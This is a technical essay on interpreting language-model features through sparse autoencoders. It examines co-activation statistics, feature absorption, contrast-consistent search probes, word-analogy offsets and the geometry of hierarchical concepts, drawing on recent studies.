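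An SAE that can use too few latents at once can lower its reconstruction error by mixing features that fire together. Suppose f₁ occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs and together with f₂ on another 40 percent, always at strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. If its two latents point exactly along f₁ and f₂, it misses one feature whenever both occur, and the expected squared error is 0.4. If the first latent turns halfway toward f₂, the SAE reconstructs the joint inputs perfectly and the inputs with f₁ alone less well, and the expected error falls to 0.2. The two latents now have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the features are perpendicular. In a larger simulation with 50 features, an SAE with too low an L0 reached an error of 2.73 with mixed latents, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit.

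*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a similar mixing in SAEs that have fewer latents than the data has features. Real SAEs probably have both problems to some extent.

This matters for the Gemma result because the SAE had an average L0 of 41. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their own SAEs on the same layer, the best L0 values were around 200 or somewhat higher, judging by how well the latents detected known concepts and how little their directions overlapped. The comparison is rough, since a narrower dictionary should need a lower L0, and the overlap measure is better at exposing clearly wrong values than at finding the right one. Still, a fivefold gap makes it plausible that some of the match between co-activation and direction comes from the SAE. An easy check would be to repeat the group comparison on an SAE that Li and colleagues used for a different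 analysis, which has the same layer and width but an L0 of 176, and see whether the match weakens.

The network itself could also produce the match. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks tend to give correlated features perpendicular directions, but place them close together when there isn't enough room. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) report that networks trained to compress records of which words appear in passages of internet text arrange features by their co-activation patterns. The match would then be something the network learned, not an artifact as in the previous explanation. Comparisons with shuffled labels and random directions cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a match far above chance. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure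 forms.

A more general worry about using strong co-activation as a sign of good features is that pairs with high phi may be the ones an SAE is most likely to have failed to separate. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular SAE training method recovers the true features of a dataset under certain conditions. One condition is that, for every pair of features, the share of one feature's inputs on which the other is also present must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In simulations with 256 features, where the threshold is 0.0625, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached it. With 16,384 features the threshold would be below 0.008, while in the first example above, 60 percent of A's passages also activate B. This evidence is only suggestive, because the condition is sufficient for recovery but may not be necessary,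 and other methods may do better.

### Co-activation within a single prompt

Deng and colleagues used co-activation on a much smaller scale and followed it with interventions. Their aim was to find the group of latents that Gemma 2 2B uses for a concept such as China, or for a relation such as "capital city of". A typical prompt gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and then asked for China's. For each prompt they built a graph as follows:

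1. At every layer, keep the latents that are among the five most active at any token.
2. Link two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlate above 0.9.
3. Remove latents that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large corpus, since these tend to be too generic to interpret.
4. Treat each connected piece of the remaining graph as a component.

They then ablated each component and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. Usually two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest.

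A correlation of 0.9 is easy to reach in such a prompt, which has only about 32 tokens and contains "China" once. Any two latents that are active only at that token have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. A latent for China, one for countries with over a billion people and one for the fourth country in a list would all be linked. The three example countries provide a partial control, because a latent that was equally active on four single-token country names would correlate with a China-only latent at just under 0.5, below the threshold for a link. But the correlation mostly shows that the latents are active at the same token.

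The components recurred across prompts. The main China component was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency, and the "language" component from prompts about China differed from the one for Nigeria by only a few links. This is a direct form of relational consistency, but the inputs varied little, since the prompts shared a template and the same three example countries. Most country components, and all the word and verb components, also begin in the first layer, where a latent's activity depends largely on the token itself, so the same word should activate much the same latents. For countries and translations, Deng and colleagues defined each final component as the intersection of those found in different prompts, so it could contain only what recurred.

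### What the interventions add

The steering experiments are a harder test. Deng and colleagues switched to a question without examples, ablated the component for the concept in the question and raised the latents in another concept's component. If they replaced China with Nigeria in this way, the model should give the answer for Nigeria. They did the same with relations, and with a concept and a relation at once.

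| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Translating words | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Transforming verbs | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

For countries, this is good evidence that the network uses the latents and that they affect the answer in the expected direction. Changing both at once gives the strongest evidence, because the two components must combine correctly on a pairing the question never mentioned. The country experiment also worked on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with rates of 0.93, 0.97 and 0.92.

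The verb results are much weaker, averaging 0.23, and they vary widely by task. Steering toward "first letter" succeeded 81 percent of the time and toward "capitalize" 31 percent, while steering toward synonyms, antonyms and the past tense never worked. Some failures suggest that a component was mislabeled. When the researchers steered toward the past tense of "sink", the model sometimes answered "sought" or "slid", so the "sink" component may represent words that begin with S. The same co-activation procedure produced this component and the successful ones.

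It is less clear how much of the success is due to co-activation, because Deng and colleagues also chose components by their effects on the output. They ranked the components by the effect of ablating them, then chose among them by hand. For countries they kept those whose ablation changed the answer in the most sensible way, and for the other tasks they combined several. For verbs they used whichever version steered best. They also chose the steering strength with the highest success rate. Changing the country succeeded 96 percent of the time at a strength of 0.10, but only 54 percent at 0.20 and 22 percent at 0.25. The table therefore shows how well the method can work after tuning, and the rates might be lower for a new set of countries.

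They compared the components with a simpler method, steering with only the single latent whose ablation had the largest effect. On country facts, this method reached 0.83, 0.83 and 0.75. The groups do better, but a single latent chosen without reference to co-activation achieves most of their effect. A better control would use equally large groups of latents chosen by their individual effects alone. If those did as well as the components, the correlation graph would be a convenient way to shortlist latents but would not be evidence of how they are organized.

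With the country components ablated, accuracy was 100 percent on verbs and 93 percent on translation. Ablating the verb components reduced accuracy to 73 percent on country facts and 64 percent on translation, so those components aren't specific to verbs.

The names come from the prompts. The catalog's labels were not an adequate substitute, because they missed Spain and other cases, and the descriptions for some of the translation-language components were about programming. Co-activation can therefore find useful latents that can't be identified from their labels. But when a prompt is ambiguous, the group name taken from it is ambiguous too, as the "sink" component shows. Only varied interventions can reveal what the group responds to.

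### Holding the topic fixed

The obvious way to control for a common cause is to hold it constant when measuring co-activation. For the court-name and Latin latents, this means computing phi on legal passages only. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) similarly restricts the analysis to one domain, then counts co-occurrence in a textbook by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. The size of the unit matters as much as the domain. Two independent latents that are each active in a tenth of sentences will both be active somewhere in about 99 percent of 50-sentence chapters, so a graph of joint chapter counts would connect them strongly.

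Researchers often don't know which topics to hold fixed. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, avoid having to choose by conditioning on the other latents. They borrow the Ising model from physics, which gives every pattern of active and inactive latents a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The term hᵢ accounts for how often the latent is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between two latents after controlling for all the others. If the dictionary contains a latent that is active on every legal passage, that latent accounts for the shared topic, and J between the latents for court names and Latin phrases should be about zero. Without such a latent, J stays positive, because the method can only correct for causes that the SAE has represented.

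Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures on nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colors, days of the week and temperature. The Ising links and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active given that another is) separated the three families most clearly. The cosine between directions and the correlation between activation strengths did not separate them. Li and colleagues compared a few very broad groups, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but the match they found between co-activation and direction may not hold for single concepts, though nine latents are too few to settle this.

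Fixing the topic can reveal a relation as well as remove one. Suppose seven latents each respond to a different day of the week, and each is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, with no overlap. Over the whole corpus, phi between any two is −0.01, which is close to zero. Among the 700 passages that mention a day, it is −0.17. The latents divide one concept between them, so their strongest relation is that they exclude one another.

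When the topic can vary, a phi that recurs across corpora suggests only that both latents respond to some kind of text the corpora share. If phi stays clearly above zero when the topic is fixed, the topic alone can't explain it. With 500 legal passages, chance alone produces values of about 0.04 in either direction, so a phi of 0.3 would be convincingly above zero. It could still come from a narrower cause, such as a subfield of law or a stock phrase that activates both latents, or from an SAE that has split one feature in two. The prompts that Deng and colleagues used control the topic about as tightly as possible, since all the tokens in a correlation come from the same few sentences on the same subject. Even there, a single shared word was enough to produce a perfect correlation, and the evidence that the network uses the latents came from changing them.

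## Relations implied by a feature's meaning

A test of co-activation can start from the latents' labels, rather than from a search of the data for pairs that stand out. If one latent represents lions and another represents animals, the animal latent should be active whenever the lion latent is, because every lion is an animal. This should hold across news, novels and encyclopedias.

This is a harder test because the researcher fixes the pair, the direction of the relation and its size before measuring anything. If the animal latent is active on 2 percent of passages, it should also be active on about 2 percent of the passages that activate an unrelated latent. A shared topic such as wildlife might raise this to 30 or 50 percent, but if the labels are right, the figure for the chosen pair should be near 100 percent. A researcher who names one pair in advance is unlikely to get such a figure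 by chance.

However, the prediction assumes that the network represents both properties, that the dictionary has a latent tracking each one, that both labels are accurate, and that the network treats every lion as an animal. A failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. A pass is strong evidence only if few alternatives would also pass.

### Negation and contrast-consistent search

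A clear-cut statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this rule to look for a model's knowledge without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question q into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No".
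2. Record the activation vector at the end of each text. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from the "No" vectors, so that the final word itself matters less.
3. Train a probe p, which turns a vector into a number between 0 and 1, to minimize this loss, averaged over the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared difference is zero when p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), the probabilities that the two texts are true, add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the other term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is near zero. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine whether a high value means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

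CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias toward one option, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a classifier trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed accurate. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS works because few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy the same consistency rules as truth.

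Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, with h(q) = 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Take a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then:

1. The squared difference is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.
2. Either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is zero, so the smaller of the two is zero and the other term vanishes as well.
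3. The average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is h(q), so the probe's answer to every question is simply whether the question has the property.

The loss is therefore as low as it can be, whatever h is. Here is an example with four questions, where h is "the question names a country":

| Question | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Country probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
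| Is Beijing in China? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Madrid in Nigeria? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The country probe gets only two of the four answers right but has the same loss as the truth probe. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign each of the four questions to one of two groups, and each way has a probe with zero loss.

A second theorem covers more realistic probes, whose outputs never quite reach 0 or 1. Any probe can be made to match any property by replacing p with 1 − p on both texts wherever the probe's answer differs from the property. This only reverses the sign inside the square, so the squared term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same if it treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, as in the corrected loss that Farquhar and colleagues used.

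The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them. The country probe can't just detect countries, because it would then output 1 on both texts and have a loss of 2. It has to combine the property with the final "Yes" or "No", and the network may not encode that combination in a form the probe can read.

This problem also occurs in practice. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, instead produced a probe that separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen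 opinion attributed to a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, this happened only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly when a text is about a company, but it did not state her opinion of the given text. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's answer on texts about companies, while performing relatively well on other topics.

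The original success of CCS seems to come mostly from comparing paired texts, and the consistency rule may have contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired vectors vary most and doesn't use negation. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original results that principal component analysis was about 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS.

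One possible defense is Burns's 2022 argument, made before these criticisms, that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents its knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because predicting internet text requires information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They also expect that adding further rules of logic would exclude "Banana" but not the beliefs of a coherent character, which would obey those rules too. In other work from 2023 that supports their view, Fabien Roger built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth.

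In the banana experiment, the activations still separated positive reviews from negative ones, though less prominently. The result therefore counts against labeling whatever the probe finds as "knowledge", not against the sentiment feature or the rule that truth respects negation. Even "Alice's opinion" may be too strong a label for the probes in the explicit version, since they might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

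### Kinds and feature absorption

Far fewer pairs of latents satisfy the relation between "lion" and "animal", because it requires the "animal" latent to be active almost everywhere the "lion" latent is. The main problem is that latents with accurate-looking labels often fail this requirement.

The earlier example of this, a latent for words beginning with S that stays at zero on "short", comes from *A is for Absorption* (2024). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also traced where the missing information went. The latent for "short" points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent does. But it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

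This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose 20 texts in a batch of 100 mention an animal other than a lion and 5 mention a lion. The network represents "animal" and "lion" along perpendicular unit directions, each at strength 1. An SAE could learn one latent for each, and both would be active on the lion texts. Or it could point the lion latent along the sum of the two directions and leave the animal latent off on those texts. The lion latent, active at √2, would then reconstruct the vector exactly on its own.

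| Over the whole batch | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents, summed over texts | 30 | 25 |
| Sum of all activations | 30 | 27.1 |
| Lion texts on which the animal latent is active | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Phi between the two latents | 0.40 | −0.11 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their activations. If an SAE can use only K latents per input, absorption frees one of them to reconstruct something else. It also reduces the predicted rate from 1 to 0 and reverses the sign of phi.

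Chanin and colleagues proved that the incentive also applies to partial absorption. Let d_A and d_L be the directions for "animal" and "lion", and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Give the animal latent the encoder direction d_A − δd_L and the decoder direction d_A. Give the lion latent the encoder direction d_L and the decoder direction d_L + δd_A. On a lion text the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

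(1 − δ)d_A + (d_L + δd_A) = d_A + d_L

which is exact for every δ. The activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty keeps falling as δ rises. (The proof lets the lion latent's decoder direction grow longer, so the saving is larger than in the table.)

They confirmed this with artificial data built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only with a general one, the general feature's latent stopped activating wherever the specific feature was present, and the two unrelated features were unaffected. When the general feature's strength varied somewhat, its latent stayed weakly active alongside the specific feature, at 0.22 instead of 1, and was inactive when the general feature was weaker than usual. Whether the predicted relation holds can therefore depend on the threshold a researcher uses to count a latent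 as active.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B. Their measured rate is conservative. It counts a word only if three things are true:

- A probe trained on the activation vectors identifies the first letter correctly, but all the main latents for that letter are silent.
- The latent with the largest ablation effect on the model's answer points at least slightly in the probe's direction.
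- That effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 on the model's raw output scale.

The rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe gets right. It leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the role. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, added methods to detect both. It also replaced ablation with a direct measure of how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this measure as more consistent across layers. The ablation version stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the first-letter information to another token by then. Unlike ablation, the newer measure doesn't provide direct evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent.

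Sometimes the general latent disappears, so the relation can't be tested. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

These failures are predictable because Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary has no latent that is active only alongside another. Dorrell did find such pairs when running an SAE for GPT-2 small on code, which is unlike the web text the SAE was trained on. One latent was active only inside nested indentation, and always together with a more general indentation latent. On web text, the first latent responds to islands and beaches. So two latents can lack a perfect "every A is a B" relation even when their labels imply one, and the relation can also hold between latents whose labels don't suggest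 it.

### Training for consistency across samples

Several new kinds of SAE are designed to prevent absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, train nested subsets of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. A small subset has too few latents to include one for lions, so it reconstructs better with an animal latent that also covers lions. OrtSAE, also from 2025, penalizes latents for having similar directions.

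*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to penalties that apply to each input separately, and adds one that applies to a whole batch. For a latent i, let ‖z_i‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch. The penalty for a pair of latents is based on ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖. In the lion example, this sum is √25 + √5, or about 7.24, with separate latents and √20 + √10, or about 7.63, with absorption. The added penalty therefore favors separate latents, reversing the usual preference.

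This part of the penalty would still favor mild absorption. If the lion latent takes over only a third of the animal feature's strength, the sum falls to 7.07. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum rises with the degree of absorption only above a certain level, which is low when the general feature is much more common than the specific one. In their SAEs, which have 65,536 latents, the condition held for 88.1 percent of 4,555 absorption pairs. The full method also multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between the two directions and applies it only to each latent and its nearest neighbor. Without this restriction, the penalty would push unrelated features to merge.

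Jin and colleagues report that the method reduces splitting and absorption while preserving reconstruction quality, which they say Matryoshka SAEs sacrifice. A dictionary trained this way should allow a fairer test of implied relations, because the penalty contains no information about which labels belong together. But the penalty could merge two real features that the network represents along similar directions.

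When the relation fails for first letters, the fault lies fairly clearly with the dictionary and with a label that omits the exceptions. "Short" does begin with S, the model can spell it, and a probe can read the letter from the activations, so neither the feature nor the logic is at fault. The inference from lion to animal is less secure. A lion latent might be active on a report about the Detroit Lions, where representing an animal would be of little use to the network.

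A looser prediction is that members of the same category should share more latents than members of different ones. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this on categories from classic psychology studies, such as birds. They grouped words by the overlap between their sets of active latents and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Gemma 3 270M, the best layer scored 0.42 with one of the SAEs, compared with 0.47 for groups based on the original activation vectors. Neither method matched people's judgments of how typical a member is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Since the original vectors also failed, the dictionary can't be the only cause, and the more doubtful assumption is that the network organizes categories as people do.

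### Combining a noun with adjectives

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents work like a list of properties, then adding "yellow" should add latents for the color and keep those for the shovel. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, each with up to five compatible adjectives, such as words for color, size or condition. They put every phrase in the sentence "This is a ...", recorded which latents were active on the noun itself, and calculated

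R = (latents active for the bare noun but not for the longer phrase) / (latents active for the bare noun)

If 50 latents are active on "shovel" and only 30 of them are still active on the same word in "yellow shovel", R is 0.4. R was typically between 0.2 and 0.6 in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth, and the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

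SAEs can pass this test on artificial data. Bolik and colleagues built activation vectors from known, nearly perpendicular feature directions, trained SAEs on them, and measured how much the latents active for a pair of features overlapped with those active for each feature alone. In the basic setup, with up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1. In a larger simulation, very narrow SAEs failed, but results improved sharply once the number of latents was close to the number of features. However, the features occurred independently, so there were no hierarchies to cause absorption.

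The design of some SAEs prevents them from passing. A top-k SAE always has the same number of active latents per token, so every latent that "yellow" adds must replace another. If k is 32 and the adjective adds six latents, six old ones must drop out, and R is at least 0.19 for a single-token noun even if the network has kept all its information about the shovel. The GPT-2 SAEs in the study are of this type, so the latents they lose are weak evidence about the network.

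For the other SAEs, Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers to check whether the lost latents had been active there. Many had been, including about 60 percent in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M. This suggests that the network had represented much of the information before it disappeared from the noun's latents. The check is imperfect because, as Dorrell found, an SAE fits other layers less well the further they are from the one it was trained on.

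They also looked at the encoder's output before the step that sets small values to zero. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80 percent of the lost latents that had been active earlier were close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. These latents had dropped below the threshold, with little sign that the network was suppressing them. In Mistral 7B, almost all were clearly negative, so no single mechanism explains the losses.

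Absorption might explain some of these losses, if a latent for a more specific kind of shovel replaces a general one. Bolik and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar trends to other SAE types. But they compared the types only across different models, so this is weak evidence. Interference is another possible explanation, since adding one direction to a vector can lower the activation of latents with other directions. When Bolik and colleagues added random latent directions to the vectors, they got losses of a similar size in some layers. In the Gemma models, however, these simulated losses occurred mainly in the early and middle layers, while the real ones tended to grow with depth.

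The assumed logic is also too strong. A yellow shovel is a shovel, but not every latent active on the word "shovel" has to describe shovels. Some may respond to a noun directly after "a", or help predict the next word, and these can reasonably change when an adjective is added. A narrower test would include only latents whose labels follow from being a shovel, such as "tool" or "digging". It would also need a null control that inserts words without changing the object, as in "This is, as it happens, a shovel". If this insertion removed as many latents as "yellow" does, the losses would reflect sensitivity to wording and position, and would be little evidence of how the network combines a noun with an adjective.

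## Geometric relations between feature directions

A feature's meaning can also predict where its direction should lie relative to others. If Gemma 2 2B represents "capital of" in the same way for every country, the step from "China" to "Beijing" should match the step from "Spain" to "Madrid". Researchers have tested three kinds of geometric relation:

- Equal offsets, where b − a ≈ d − c and the four points form a parallelogram. If the two offsets have the same direction but different lengths, the shape is a trapezoid.
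- Right angles, where the dot product of two directions (or of two differences between directions) is zero.
- Simplices, where k points are the corners of a shape with k − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three points or a tetrahedron for four.

A trained SAE's feature directions are the same for every input text, so the tests vary the concepts and check whether one relation holds across many countries or categories.

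### Offsets and the king and queen analogy

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on the vectors from word2vec, a small network that learns one vector per word from the words around it, could solve word analogies. In the best-known example, king − man + woman lands near queen. To complete "a is to a* as b is to what?", the method computes a* − a + b and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

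Most studies excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed them, and the nearest word was then b ("king" in the royal example) in 93 percent of cases and a* in another 5 percent.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into parts that help to explain this. Suppose all word vectors have length 1. Let o = a* − a be the offset in the question, and let o′ = b* − b be the offset that leads to the right answer, b*. The right answer beats b by

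(b + o)·(b* − b) = b·o′ + o·o′

Because b and b* have the same length, b·o′ equals −‖o′‖²/2. If the two offsets are equally long, the method returns b* instead of b only when the cosine between them is above 0.5. A cosine of 0.4 would be far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the method would still return b. The failure therefore shows that the offsets are not equal, but they could still be related.

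Excluding the question's words makes the test too easy. The plural of a noun is often its nearest neighbor, so a method that ignores the offset can find it. Linzen measured this with simple baselines:

| Method, with the question's words excluded | Average accuracy | Accuracy on plurals |
|---|---|---|
| Return the word nearest to b | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Full method, a* − a + b | 0.60 | higher than 0.70 |

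Moving from b in the opposite direction, by −(a* − a), still gave the right plural 45 percent of the time. A better baseline, which uses a* + b and ignores a, averaged 0.31. The offset therefore accounts for only about half of the reported accuracy.

Linzen also reversed the questions, which should make no difference if the offsets are consistent. Accuracy on US cities and their states fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because two cities with exactly the same offset to Illinois would have the same vector. But accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.53 on common capitals, where each country has only one capital.

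### When it is legitimate to remove directions

Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms and trapezoids in Gemma 2 2B. They clustered the differences between pairs of vectors, expecting differences such as Vienna − Austria and Bern − Switzerland to fall into one cluster. They found mostly noise among SAE directions.

To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the activation vectors of early layers, where many latents correspond to a single token. These vectors did not form good parallelograms either. In the first layer, the differences between vectors varied most along a direction that mainly tracked the length of the words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", so this direction distorted the offset between their vectors. They also found other distractor directions, some with no clear interpretation.

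Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which vectors in the same group are similar and vectors in different groups are far apart. Using it to remove the distractors made the clusters much tighter and the parallelograms much better. The improvement was in the activation vectors, so it doesn't show that SAE latents form parallelograms.

LDA uses the relation labels to choose what to keep, so it optimizes the same property that the result is supposed to demonstrate. This is a problem even though removing word length seems reasonable, since it has nothing to do with capitals. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes an extreme case called data piling. Suppose there are 100 offsets in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, with 50 labeled "capital" and 50 labeled "currency". Finding a direction w along which all the capital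 offsets have the value 1 and all the currency offsets have the value 0 means solving 100 equations with 2,304 unknowns. Whenever the offsets are linearly independent, a solution exists for every way of assigning the labels, so shuffled labels would give equally perfect groups.

With more offsets than dimensions, LDA can no longer do this exactly, but it can still overfit. Plotting in two dimensions adds to the problem because two random offsets in a plane point within 10 degrees of each other about one time in 18, while in 2,304 dimensions this practically never happens.

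One safeguard is to fit the projection on some word pairs and check the parallelograms on others. Another is to repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels. Li and colleagues report neither for this step. A researcher could also estimate the word-length direction from unrelated words, without using the relation labels.

Another way to choose is to use the network's own weights. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) does this with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. Earlier work had found that some heads in Llama-2-7b copy the meanings of words and others copy their exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues summed the weight matrices of the top 80 meaning-copying heads and applied the result to the activation vectors. Accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing rose from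 47 to 80 percent. The candidate answers included the question's own words but were limited to the words in each task, which made the test easier than searching a whole vocabulary.

This removal is much easier to defend, because the researchers had chosen the heads for copying, not for solving analogies. The gain also depended on which heads they used. The token-copying heads worked better for changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding", and the sum of all heads did worse than the right selection on most tasks. Just 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough to maintain performance. These heads read the subspace during normal operation, so the result also gives some reason to think that the network uses it, though Feucht and colleagues did not test whether changing the offsets changed the output accordingly.

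Some relations cannot produce equal offsets, no matter how good the projection is. If "opposite" had a single offset, the step from "possible" to "impossible" would equal the step back, so the offset would have to be zero. The absence of parallelograms for such words is therefore not evidence against features.

### Hierarchies as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived right angles and simplices from what a concept's vector should do. At its last step, a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation vector with that token's unembedding vector. Park and colleagues first transform the unembedding vectors γ(y) by whitening them:

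g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Whitening subtracts the average vector from the vocabulary's vectors, then stretches or shrinks the space until they vary equally in every direction. If the activation vectors undergo the inverse transformation, the model's predictions do not change. The predictions therefore can't determine which angles are the right ones to measure, so whitening needs its own justification. Park and colleagues chose it because earlier work suggested that it gives perpendicular directions to concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language.

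Their argument for hierarchies goes as follows:

1. Adding a vector ℓ to the final activation vector changes the log-odds between two tokens by ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).
2. Adding the "animal" vector should make animals more likely without making "dog" more likely relative to "eagle". All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with it, and a suitable choice of origin makes the dot product zero for all other words.
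3. This shared value also fixes the vector's length. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal then changes only the odds of mammals relative to other animals.
4. The "animal" vector must not change those odds, so ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

For example, the vector for "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), with (1, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (1, 0, 1) for "bird". "Mammal" and "bird" each add a perpendicular vector to "animal", and the cosine between them is 0.5 because they share the "animal" component.

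Simplices follow from a similar argument. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one line, no direction along that line would make "fish" more likely without changing the relative probabilities of "mammal" and "bird". So if the model can adjust the three probabilities freely, the vectors must form a triangle.

### The evidence from WordNet

Park and colleagues tested this on the first-generation Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, then projected the unembedding vectors of the other 30 percent onto it. The theory predicts a value of 1 for words in the category and 0 for others, and the results were close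 to these values. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0.

They then measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between child and parent:

| Vectors | Estimated from all words | Estimated from a separate random 70 percent for each category |
|---|---|---|
| Original | near 0 | near 0 |
| Shuffled among words | near 0 | around −0.2 |
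| Original, with a random category as the parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |

The shuffled vectors pass the first version of the test, which means that it doesn't depend on meaning. Park and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose a parent category has N words, n of which belong to the child, and treat the shuffled vectors as perpendicular with squared length d. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

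v_child·v_parent = n·d / (n·N) = d/N

v_parent·v_parent = N·d / N² = d/N

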